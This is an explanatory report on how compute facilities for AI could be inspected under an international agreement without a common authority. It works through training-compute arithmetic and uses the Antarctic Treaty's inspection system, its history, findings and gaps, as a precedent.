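# Inspection and self-policing of AI compute facilities outside any single state's authority

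## Compute facilities and the problem of checking them without a common authority

A compute facility is a site where an operator (a company, an agency or a consortium) trains or runs AI systems on AI chips, with the power, cooling and network the chips need. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. The most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of these chips, so people who design international agreements on AI tend to start with the facilities. Someone who knows where the chips are and what they have computed also knows a good deal about who is building which AI systems.

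A government can regulate AI compute facilities in its own country, send inspectors and close those that break the law, but no government can do this for the whole world. Most of today's facilities are on the territory of a state whose rivals have no reason to trust its assurances. Others might one day orbit the Earth, float on the high seas or be run jointly by several states. It is an open question whether states could check such facilities by inspecting each other as equals and policing themselves, and nobody has tried it for AI. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the technical options, described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and noted that they depend on technical tools that do not yet meet the standard governments would need.

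### What a facility contains

The basic unit is the rack, a metal cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat.

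A data center's buildings and outdoor equipment are hard to hide from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the main halls, substations, generators and cooling towers among the features an analyst can usually identify in an image with half-metre resolution. Satellites cannot see the chips inside, so an outsider can roughly estimate a facility's capacity from the images but cannot learn what it computes. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large sites, says it often does not know for sure who is using the computers in a finished one.

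Companies build where they can get enough electricity. Distance from customers hardly matters for most language-model work. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Even from the Moon, the delay would be only about two seconds. A facility in a remote or ownerless place could therefore serve its customers well enough if it had the power.

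### Training, running and the count of operations

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the next token (roughly a word or part of one), and adjust the parameters so that it does slightly better. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, uses only the prediction step and leaves the parameters unchanged.

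The unit for both is the operation, a single arithmetic step, which specialists write as FLOP (floating-point operation). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, at about four. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

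For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more careful count gives 4.06 × 10^25, which is close enough for most purposes. One can also reach the total from the hardware:

training operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step.

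The same chips can run both training and inference, so an inspector would have to distinguish the two by their pattern of use. The largest training runs keep thousands of closely linked chips busy for two to four months, whereas inference spreads easily over smaller sites.

Counting chips and operations is practical, even though the worry is about what a model can do, because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to track. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme for tracking them needs the cooperation of fairly few firms. Developers can also estimate how many operations a training run will use before it starts,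 but not what the resulting model will be able to do.

The number of operations used in training is still a crude measure of a model's ability. Algorithms improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Developers also improve models after the main training run, using methods that may need little computation, and let them "think" for longer when answering, which the training total does not include. Erben and colleagues still regard training operations as the best proxy available before a model's release, and recommend using them to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. This modest use is sensible, because a regulator can use a threshold to decide which models to examine but cannot conclude that a model below it is safe.

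### An example facility

A hypothetical facility has 70,000 AI chips and a 100-megawatt power supply. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, close to that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 40%, the middle of the usual range.

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^19) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

The largest training runs probably passed the target of 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as potentially posing a systemic risk, and Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26.

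| Size of the run (operations) | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 8 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 83 days | 41 days | 28 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 413 days | 207 days | 138 days |

The example facility could cross the European threshold in less than a week, and it could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations between two yearly visits. A rule written in operations has to specify how to count them, because chips of this kind typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At the same utilisation, switching to 8-bit numbers would shorten the 41-day run to about 21 days.

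The example facility is large by current standards but not exceptional. Individual AI sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the thirteen large American sites in its database hold the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, an average of some 190,000 each, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide by late 2025. The example facility would have about half a percent of the world total. Its power works out to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about the same as each GPU's share of an NVL72 rack.

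### Rule, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate three tasks: making rules, verifying that parties comply, and responding when they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), cites the division of labour in nuclear affairs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance but does not punish violators itself. It refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

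Each job can fail while the others succeed. Inspectors might prove that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but if the model is dangerous anyway, the rule was a poor one. Or they might catch a violation in time and find no state willing to act on it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want verification to be early enough that a cheat gains no meaningful lead, and reliable enough that cheating is very likely to be detected. They leave the penalties to later work.

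These categories sometimes overlap. A chip that blocks unlicensed work would both verify and enforce. A state that turns inspectors away hides the evidence, but Baker and colleagues note that the other parties can treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

How much doubt to tolerate is also a political question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which Washington and Moscow each named a number of inspections it could accept. These numbers were set by political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate, not by seismologists. The treaty of that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

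As for the rules themselves, an inspector of AI facilities might face any of the following.

- A chip count. The parties agree that a facility, or a country, may hold only so many AI chips. The inspector has to count them and to satisfy herself that there are no others elsewhere.
- A ban on training runs above a certain size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training. Here the inspector has to show that something did not happen.
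- A duty to declare large runs. The run is lawful and the offence is to keep quiet about it. European law already obliges developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 line. In a model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before they start, and the owner of the chips would confirm the notice before giving them access.
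- A safety standard for deployment. A developer might have to test whether a model helps people to make weapons of mass destruction, and to fix what the tests reveal, before releasing it to millions of users. The inspector needs to know that the model on the chips is the one that passed.

Counting is probably the easiest of these because an inspector can touch the objects being counted. The rest concern what the chips did or are doing. For all of them, Baker and colleagues divide the work into two parts. The inspector must confirm that the computing a party has declared is what the party claims it is and complies with the rules. The inspector must also confirm that the party has no undeclared large-scale computing, whether at a declared facility (one whose existence and contents it has reported) or at a hidden one. A rational cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected.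 The system is therefore only about as good as its weakest check, and a perfect audit of the example facility would be of little use if a second one went undiscovered.

### What "outside any single national authority" can mean

The phrase covers three situations.

- The facility is in a place that no state owns, such as orbit or the high seas, where the law of space or of the sea determines who has any say over it.
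- Several states run it together, as in the "neutral data centers" that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions, which the parties would jointly build and physically guard.
- It stands on one state's land, under that state's law, and other states must be able to trust what happens there.

The last is the usual case today, and domestic law alone does not resolve it, because a developer who dislikes one country's rules can rent chips in another.

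### Why Antarctica is the comparison

Antarctica has had a working inspection system without a common authority for more than sixty years. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, during the Cold War and with their territorial disputes there unresolved. They agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, and Article VII gave each of them the right to send inspectors. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, stress how unusual this was, since the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection of national facilities in other arms-control talks throughout the period.

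The parties soon used the right. New Zealand, Australia and Britain inspected American stations in 1963, according to *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (The Press, New Zealand, 1966). In January 1964, little more than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, two groups of American observers toured the stations of six other countries. One group took an interpreter and visited the Soviet stations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the tour. Australia has since sent out inspection teams 12 times, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* contrasts these national teams, which answer to their own governments, with the international teams sent by the IAEA.

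That makes Antarctica the natural precedent for equals who accept no common authority, but it may be a poor guide to AI. A visitor can see a military base, but a hall of AI chips looks the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Wasil and colleagues think that visits to data centres could detect forbidden training only if the chips kept some log of their activity. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, similarly finds older inspection regimes in general useful for designing an AI treaty but insufficient for monitoring the technology.

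Suppose inspectors from a rival state arrive at the example facility. Does any law entitle them to enter, and does the answer change if the facility is on a ship or in orbit? How much warning has the operator had, and what could it have switched off or moved in that time? Can the inspectors count 70,000 chips and be confident that none are missing? Can they find out what those chips did over the past 41 days without learning the operator's secrets? Would competing operators report one another for cheating? If the inspectors find a violation, who or what would make the violator stop?

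## How inspections under the Antarctic Treaty work

Antarctic inspectors check compliance with the peaceful-purposes rule in Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which prohibits any military measure, such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V also bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. States may still send soldiers and military equipment to support science or other peaceful work, since armed forces own much of the transport that can reach Antarctica. The presence of soldiers therefore does not prove a violation, and inspectors have to find out what the soldiers are doing.

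### Who may inspect, and what

Under Article VII, each Consultative Party has its own right to inspect. Consultative Parties are the states that take part in decisions at the treaty's regular meetings, and there are 29 of them according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. Each one designates its own nationals as observers, the treaty's word for inspectors, and sends their names to the other Consultative Parties, which have no right to reject them. Observers then have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". An inspection requires neither a suspected breach nor a committee's approval.

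Observers may inspect all stations, installations and equipment, but they may inspect ships and aircraft only where these load or unload cargo or people. Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within the treaty area, so observers cannot stop a ship under way. Guidance that the parties adopted in 1995, reprinted in *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, limits boarding to vessels that fly the flag of a treaty party, unless the master explicitly consents. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, Australian observers made the first inspection of the French supply ship L'Astrolabe in December 2023. Under rules like these, observers could not inspect a floating compute facility while it stayed at sea.

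Consultative Parties may also observe any area from the air at any time, but they seldom do. Press and McGee suggest that more flights and newer airborne technology could help reach more sites and let states without large fleets take part. Australia observed Russia's Molodezhnaya station from the air in 2010 and its Leningradskaya station, which Russia no longer runs all year round, in 2011. Australian observers reached Molodezhnaya on the ground in 2020, the first to do so since 1983. From an aircraft, they could have seen whether the station had new buildings, but very little of what went on indoors.

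Each party must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written by the former American diplomat William Muntean and published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how this works. For many years the parties exchanged diplomatic notes. In 2012 they agreed to use a web-based system maintained by the treaty's secretariat, and they added topics that the treaty does not mention, such as research rockets. Many of the reports are missing or incomplete, but in principle every Antarctic station is a declared facility, and observers check whether the declaration is true.

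The observers' report then goes to the Consultative Parties' representatives at their regular meeting, but the meeting does not rule on it. Nine governments and an environmental coalition compared their experience of inspections in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017). Argentina pointed out that, strictly speaking, an inspection report's recommendations express only the opinion of the party that wrote them. If parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article XI obliges them to keep seeking a peaceful settlement. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if all of them consent.

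### Why states accepted it

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and Russia have made no claims but maintain that they have grounds to make them.

The dispute over territory complicates the right to inspect. Suppose a British observer visits an Argentine station on land that both countries claim. If she shows her passport at the door, Argentina might later cite this as proof that Britain recognised its authority, while Britain might cite her walking in without asking as proof that it did not. Article IV removes this problem by providing that nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. It also bars states from making new claims or enlarging old ones, but does not require any state to give up a claim or recognise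 one.

The drafters of an AI treaty could use this device for a site whose ownership is disputed. It would not help with a facility on undisputed national soil, because the difficulty there is the host's authority to keep people out.

Under Article VIII of the Antarctic Treaty, inspectors (called "observers") and their staff are subject only to their own state's jurisdiction for anything they do in Antarctica in the course of their duties, so a host country cannot prosecute them for trespass or spying. The same protection covers scientists on exchange at another country's station. The parties did not settle who has jurisdiction over everyone else, but agreed to consult each other immediately in any dispute about it.

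Not every party to the treaty has the right to inspect. The twelve original signatories hold it automatically, but a state that joins later has it only while it conducts "substantial research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. The treaty had 54 parties in mid-2021, according to *南極条約協議国会議（ATCM）等の状況* (2021), the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of that year's meeting, and nearly half of them had no right to inspect. Parties without the right can still be inspected. Belarus, which cannot inspect because it is not a Consultative Party, received Australian observers at its Mountain Evening station in January 2020.

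This condition limits the right of inspection to states with a presence in Antarctica. Most of these states also run stations that others can inspect, which gives them a reason to conduct inspections as they would want their own stations inspected. The equivalent for AI would be to reserve inspection for states with large compute facilities. The same reciprocity might then develop, but most of the world would have to rely on what a few competitors reported about each other.

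### American teams and Soviet stations

Herman Phleger, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that inspection would protect the parties against violations and give them practical experience of how international inspection works in detail. According to CSIS, Washington hoped to move on from Antarctica to agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament, which Moscow was unwilling to accept at the time. Antarctica was a fairly low-risk place to practise, since neither side's security depended on anything it kept there.

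American negotiators also insisted that each state be free to send its own inspection team. CSIS traces this demand to the difficulties the United States had when it tried to conduct inspections with several other countries during the Korean War. A mixed team has to agree on where to go, when to go and what to write, and a member government that wants to protect the inspected side can cause delay at every step. A national team needs only its own government's decision, but its report is less credible to other governments. A government that distrusts Washington has little reason to believe an American report, although it can always send its own observers if it is a Consultative Party.

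States may still inspect jointly, and several governments told the 2017 group that joint inspections had helped them share costs and language skills. Germany wanted no more than three parties on a team. The United States, which had first insisted on the choice between individual and joint inspections nearly sixty years earlier, wanted no official policy favouring either.

The United States meant its first inspection tour, in 1964, to look friendly. Secretary of State Dean Rusk instructed the observers to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been cooperative and that American policy was to preserve that cooperation. The government then published the findings instead of classifying them.

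It is hard to tell whether Moscow learned anything from this. Press and McGee regard the Soviet acceptance of inspectors as a precedent that prepared the way for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. That is plausible for the space treaty, which followed within a decade, but less so for the missile treaty, which came 28 years after the Antarctic one, when much else had changed in Moscow. CSIS thinks the Soviet government's general opposition to inspection probably also made it reluctant to use its own right to inspect in Antarctica. Russia did take part in two inspections in 2012, both jointly with the United States.

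### The Environmental Protocol and the checklists

The 1959 treaty opened places and equipment to observers but did not mention documents. The Protocol on Environmental Protection, adopted in 1991 and in force since 1998, added limited access to them. Under Article 14, parties must cooperate fully with observers and show them the records that the Protocol requires a station to keep, but they need not show its other papers. In 2021 the Protocol had 41 parties and the treaty had 54, so some treaty parties had not accepted these obligations.

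This is probably the closest thing in Antarctica to inspecting the activity logs of AI chips. Negotiators of an AI treaty who wanted to follow the Protocol would have to specify which logs an operator must keep before inspectors could ask to see them.

The Protocol also sets out what happens to a report:

1. The inspecting state sends it to the states whose stations, ships or aircraft it covers.
2. Those states have an opportunity to comment.
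3. The report and the comments go to all the parties and to the Protocol's environmental committee.
4. The next Consultative Meeting considers them.
5. The report and the comments become public.

The right to comment is a modest but useful protection where there is no judge. A government that thinks the inspectors made a mistake can put its answer beside the accusation, and other governments can read both.

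Under the same article, the Consultative Meeting may appoint its own observers alongside the national ones. It had never done so by 2017, as France noted in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's report that year. France thought such teams might be a good way to choose the right targets and involve more states in inspections. The parties have had the option of a common inspectorate for decades but have preferred to keep sending their own observers.

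The parties adopted four checklists in 1995 to help observers prepare, covering stations, vessels, abandoned stations and waste disposal sites, and revised them in 2010. The 1995 station checklist has 21 headings, which cover details from the number of clinic beds to the fuel pipes. Only two headings, on firearms and explosives and on military support, deal directly with what the treaty was written to prevent. Those two contain five items in total, compared with fifteen under waste management.

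The lists are optional, and the parties stated in 1995 that nobody should use them as a questionnaire. Press and McGee find that the lists still generally shape how observers work. Under the 1995 guidance, a report should make clear which facts the observers saw for themselves and which they took from documents, a practice that would suit any inspectorate.

Governments disagree about whether to complete the inspection checklist before a visit. Argentina and France fill it in for their own stations in advance, and Argentina argued in 2017 that this leaves more time for looking around. Norway was doubtful because it thought inspectors' findings on site were the interesting part, and that inspectors might do better to see a station before completing the form. Norway's seems the stronger argument where a state has something to hide, because inspectors given a completed form are likely to focus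 on what that state chose to include.

They also disagree about advance notice. South Africa expected unannounced visits to cause difficulties because the right people and papers might not be available. Australia mentioned safety and the need for local transport. The United States and the environmental coalition replied that inspectors must still be able to arrive without notice. In practice safety usually takes priority, and Press and McGee report that most stations learn of a visit in advance.

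### The American inspection of February 2020

In February 2020, Muntean led the first American inspection since 2012, in the Ross Sea region. His account for CSIS describes the process from choosing the sites to publishing the report.

The State Department and the Coast Guard supplied the U.S. team's national security experts, and the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied its experts in Antarctic science, logistics and environmental rules. Any member could collect information on any subject. Before leaving, the team read the inspected states' filings in the electronic reporting system and other public sources. They travelled on the Coast Guard icebreaker Polar Star, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*, so they did not depend on the inspected states for transport.

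The Americans chose five sites. Three were stations: South Korea's Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli, and the one China was building on Inexpressible Island and later named Qinling. The others were a runway Italy was building near its station and a specially protected natural area. Much of this was new since the last American visit. The runway interested the Americans because aircraft bound for their McMurdo station, 200 miles away, sometimes meet bad weather and have to fly back to New Zealand. They also wanted to know how well the neighbouring stations could cope with an emergency, since McMurdo would probably have to send help.

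In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the names of the observers and their agencies, as the treaty requires, but did not mention destinations or aims. New Zealand, which claims the Ross Sea area, did not learn of the visit in advance. Muntean takes this to show that a territorial claim cannot block an inspection.

American law slightly reduced the secrecy. Entering a specially protected area requires a permit, and the government must publish every application. The National Science Foundation's *Notice of Permit Applications Received Under the Antarctic Conservation Act of 1978* (2019), published on 27 December, listed seven protected areas that Muntean's team might enter during the coming year. One was the area in Terra Nova Bay that the team did visit, but others were as far away as King George Island, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. A careful reader would have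 known that American inspectors were coming but could not have been sure where.

The team notified all three stations at the same time, about 36 hours before it reached the first, Jang Bogo, so the later stations had more warning. Muntean calls this notice a customary courtesy, which reduces disruption and the risk of an accident in transit. He still describes the visit as a surprise inspection. That is fair for large objects, since nobody can dismantle a runway in a day and a half. But a station could hide a few rifles in that time, and an operator could stop a training run long before the inspectors landed.

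Each station gave the observers access to every area. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. There were military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty allows, and the report concluded that none of the stations had broken the rule on peaceful use. The main evidence for this access is the team leader's account, but Australian observers reported similar access at two of the stations. They had visited Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island on 5 January, a month earlier, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* says they could enter all areas and got answers to all their questions.

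The American inspectors made mild recommendations. They encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its Italian and South Korean neighbours, and all countries to share more information. They also strongly encouraged China to submit its final environmental evaluation for the new station. China did so in October 2021, about twenty months after the visit, but the Protocol already required the evaluation, so it is uncertain how much the inspectors contributed.

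The United States released the report to the treaty parties and the public. The other governments could not formally discuss it until June 2021, sixteen months after the inspection, because the pandemic delayed the meeting planned for Helsinki in 2020. France hosted it online instead. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) reports that the next American inspection, also unannounced, took place in January 2026, when observers visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills.

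### What the system presupposes

Four conditions make all this easier in Antarctica than it would be for AI.

- There are few sites. In early 2020 thirty nations ran 76 stations, 40 of them all year round. The largest AI facilities may not be much harder to cover: all the AI computing power delivered by late 2025 would fill about 210 sites the size of the example facility. The trouble would come from operators who spread their chips over many small ones.
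- The forbidden things, such as weapons and fortifications, are mostly visible, unlike a forbidden training run.
- Stations have few commercial secrets. The parties have already promised to share their scientific plans and results as far as is practicable, so a state loses little when foreigners walk through every room and publish what they saw. The operator of an AI facility could lose the designs and model parameters that its business depends on.
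- Nobody's home territory is involved. Most AI facilities are on the kind of territory where the Soviet Union went on refusing inspectors.

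## What Antarctic inspections have found and what they have missed

In more than sixty years of inspections, no team is known to have found a military base or a weapons test in Antarctica. Supporters of the treaty often cite this as evidence that inspection works. Whether it is depends on how closely the observers looked and whether anyone wanted to cheat.

### Counting the inspections

The treaty's secretariat counted 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, according to CSIS. But *The utility of inspections* (Harding, Strachan and Innes, 2016), a student study at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reports 386 inspections since 1962 by 23 of the 29 Consultative Parties.

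The secretariat counts missions, so the American tour of February 2020 is one inspection on its list, although the team went to five sites. Harding and colleagues appear to count every station, vessel, protected area or refuge that a team visited. This reading is plausible because Britain inspected 138 sites in eight missions, or about 17 per mission. All countries together made 386 visits in some 60 missions, or a little over six per mission.

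The total number of inspections has grown slowly since 2020. Australia now counts twelve missions of its own, up from ten, and the United States completed another in January 2026. That brings the total to at least 63, or more if other states have also sent teams. The American total is uncertain. CSIS put it at 17 by February 2020, but HSToday reported that year's mission as the fifteenth, and Muntean, who wrote the CSIS analysis, called the January 2026 mission the sixteenth. These sources may count joint tours differently.

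| State | Missions, 1961 to February 2020 | Missions joined, 1998 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 (or 15) | 5 |
| Australia | 10 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 5 |
| China | 2 | 1 |

The right-hand column comes from the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's 2017 review. France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway and Russia each joined two missions in those years, and eleven other states besides China joined one. Nine Consultative Parties therefore took no part.

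Inspections have become more frequent. States sent 13 missions before 1985, eight of them American, and 47 in the 35 years after that. Cold War rivalry gave rise to the inspections, but they continued after it ended, and the number of countries taking part rose from 12 in the first three decades to 22 in the next three.

Inspections are still rare for any single station. The 386 visits average about seven a year. With 76 stations in early 2020, inspectors would have visited each one roughly once in eleven years, even if every visit had been to a station rather than a ship or a penguin colony. The example facility could complete more than ninety training runs of 10^26 operations between two such visits.

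### Where inspectors rarely go

The visits are also unevenly spread. Claimant states, with Australia the main exception, tend to inspect within the territory they claim. Only two of Britain's eight missions went outside its claim, and Argentina and Chile had never inspected outside theirs. CSIS suggests that claimants have transport and experience in these areas and want to know what other countries are doing in "their" part of the continent.

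The 2017 review listed at least 36 facilities that no team had inspected since the Environmental Protocol took effect in 1998. Many were summer camps, and some had stood empty for years, but others were permanent stations. Inspectors had last visited Argentina's Belgrano II in 1982 and France's Dumont d'Urville in 1994. They had never visited China's Kunlun, which opened in 2009 on the high inland plateau.

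Russia's Progress, a year-round station that dates from 1989, had not been inspected either. A joint American and Russian team inspected the Chinese and Indian stations near it in the Larsemann Hills in 2012 but left Progress out, possibly because Russia was one of the inspecting countries. American observers inspected a Russian station in those hills in January 2026. The inspecting powers' own bases could also go long periods without inspection. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Australian observers' visit to the American station at McMurdo in January 2005 was the first inspection there since the parties adopted the Protocol in 1991.

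Governments disagreed in 2017 about whether to fill these gaps. Germany, Spain and South Africa wanted to circulate the list so that future teams could include the missing sites. France replied that a lack of earlier visits could not be the only reason to choose a site. Australia preferred to spend scarce resources on major facilities, where the environmental risk is greater. Australia's approach is sensible for finding fuel leaks but makes less sense for detecting concealment, because a government with something to hide would choose the kind of small, remote site that inspectors skip.

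Limited transport explains much of this. France noted that the cost of flights and the shortage of ships and aircraft keep some countries from inspecting at all. The United States, the most frequent inspector, is losing some of its capacity. It withdrew its last research ship in 2025 and for the first time in six decades had no icebreaker in the Southern Ocean, according to The Standard's *Antarctic talks in Japan*.

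### What the observers found

The most detailed recent account is the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections* (2020). Four observers (the division's director, a lawyer, a policy adviser and a field leader) inspected six stations between 5 January and 2 February. Four of the stations had never been inspected before. The team judged that all six complied with the treaty's rule on peaceful use, and most of its criticism concerned fuel and waste.

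Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, was by far the worst. The team saw about 60 buildings, most of them out of use and many wrecked by wind or standing in meltwater. The station had around 15 fuel tanks, each with an estimated capacity of over a million litres. One near the shore had burst after a flash flood, leaving oil sludge in its base and fuel in the surrounding rock. Seven people were working there that summer, partly to clean up. The observers thought these workers would need far more help to make real progress.

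The newer stations had smaller faults. At China's camp on Inexpressible Island, a rubber hose lying on the ground carried fuel from single-walled tanks to the generators. Belarus was draining filtered washing water onto ice-free rock, which the Protocol may prohibit. At China's Taishan camp, the observers worried that the fuel pipes in a building under the snow might leak or catch fire.

Taishan also had an optical telescope, and the station's scientists told the team that their research included detecting debris in low Earth orbit. An instrument that can track debris can in principle also track satellites. The Australians recorded the telescope and found no breach. This was reasonable, because the treaty permits scientific instruments and inspectors can't tell from the equipment who else receives the data. CSIS therefore recommends that inspectors pay more attention to telescopes and satellite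 ground equipment.

The five-day American inspection of January 2026 took place amid this kind of suspicion, and the Department of Defense was among the agencies that took part. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, cites a former White House official who said Washington was concerned about Chinese stations serving both civilian and military purposes. The Chinese embassy replied that China's activities comply with the treaty. According to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the parties welcomed the American report in Hiroshima that May. The communiqué mentions no accusation of a breach.

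### How much the observers could see

The Australian team reported full access everywhere in 2020. One member recalled in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* that no part of any station was off limits. But Germany's Gondwana station was empty and locked, as Germany had warned beforehand, and the observers looked through the windows. At Molodezhnaya, some buildings and rooms were locked and others were too dangerous to enter. "Full access" seems to mean that nobody turned the observers away, even though they did not see every room.

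The observers also depended on the people they were inspecting. The Russian expedition drove them to and from the airfield and housed and fed them at Molodezhnaya for more than a week, because bad weather prolonged the visit. The two sides communicated through translation software. Such hospitality is normal in Antarctica, and a station full of rusting machinery is hard to hide, but inspectors who relied on their hosts this much would be poorly placed to find something small.

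Two inspections of South Korea's Jang Bogo station offer a rare chance to compare teams. Australian inspectors visited on 5 January 2020 and reported that the station used no military personnel. American inspectors visited about a month later and found some. The military personnel may have arrived between the visits, or the two teams may have asked different questions. The Australian report does not make clear whether the inspectors checked for military personnel themselves or relied on what station staff told them.

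Neither finding implied a violation. But two competent teams with cooperative hosts reached different answers about the presence of soldiers, a basic fact directly relevant to the treaty's purpose.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

Australia had reported the decay at Molodezhnaya to the other parties after observing the station from the air in 2010. The team on the ground found much the same problems a decade later. Russia, China and Germany sent no comments on the new reports on their stations, and South Korea offered minor corrections.

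In 2014, nine countries led by Britain tried to make better use of such reports by bringing an analysis of the previous ten years of inspections to the Consultative Meeting in Brasília. In that decade, inspectors from 15 countries visited more than 50 stations, ten ships, 13 historic monuments and eight specially protected areas. The same faults recurred often enough to justify general recommendations, such as installing fire alarms, treating waste water better, and sharing power and internet connections between neighbouring stations.

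According to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal Antarctic Science, the proposal failed because it implied that inspected states should report back on what they had fixed. Some parties objected that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty and make the recommendations more than advice. After a long discussion, the meeting agreed on little more than a searchable archive of inspection reports.

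The question came up again in the 2017 review. Most of the governments that answered wanted some way to check on progress, and Britain and France suggested inviting inspected states to report two or three years after a visit. Argentina, Spain and the United States stressed that recommendations are not binding. The United States added that the people who run a station may have good reasons to disagree with a team that spent a few hours there, and may not find its recommendations "entirely valid".

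Norway made the most useful suggestion, to separate breaches of the treaty from recommendations so that formal follow-up could be reserved for breaches. An AI agreement would need the same distinction. Operators would reasonably resist having to respond to every piece of advice, but an inspection would be almost pointless if a finding of illegal training went unanswered.

Harding and colleagues went further and recommended an independent inspectorate, a fixed schedule and compulsory follow-up. The parties could move toward this without changing any rules if the Consultative Meeting used its dormant power to appoint its own observers. The Hiroshima communiqué does not indicate that the meeting has done so since the 2017 review, and it mentions only the American inspection. Because the meeting decides by consensus, a state that expected an unwelcome visit could presumably block the appointment.

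### Gaps in the declarations

Inspectors rely on what states have declared in advance, and many states declare little. By the 2023 Consultative Meeting, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years, according to CSIS. The number of parties filing had fallen by 20% over the same period. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, while it was setting up its facility on Inexpressible Island, but later submitted reports for the two most recent seasons.

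Even the states that file almost never fill in the section on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. This information is probably the most important for a treaty against militarisation. With it, the two teams at Jang Bogo could also have checked the people they met against a list.

States face no penalty for leaving their reports blank. In Hiroshima the parties adopted a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use the reporting system. This may help when a government is disorganised, but it is unlikely to persuade one that doesn't want to disclose the information.

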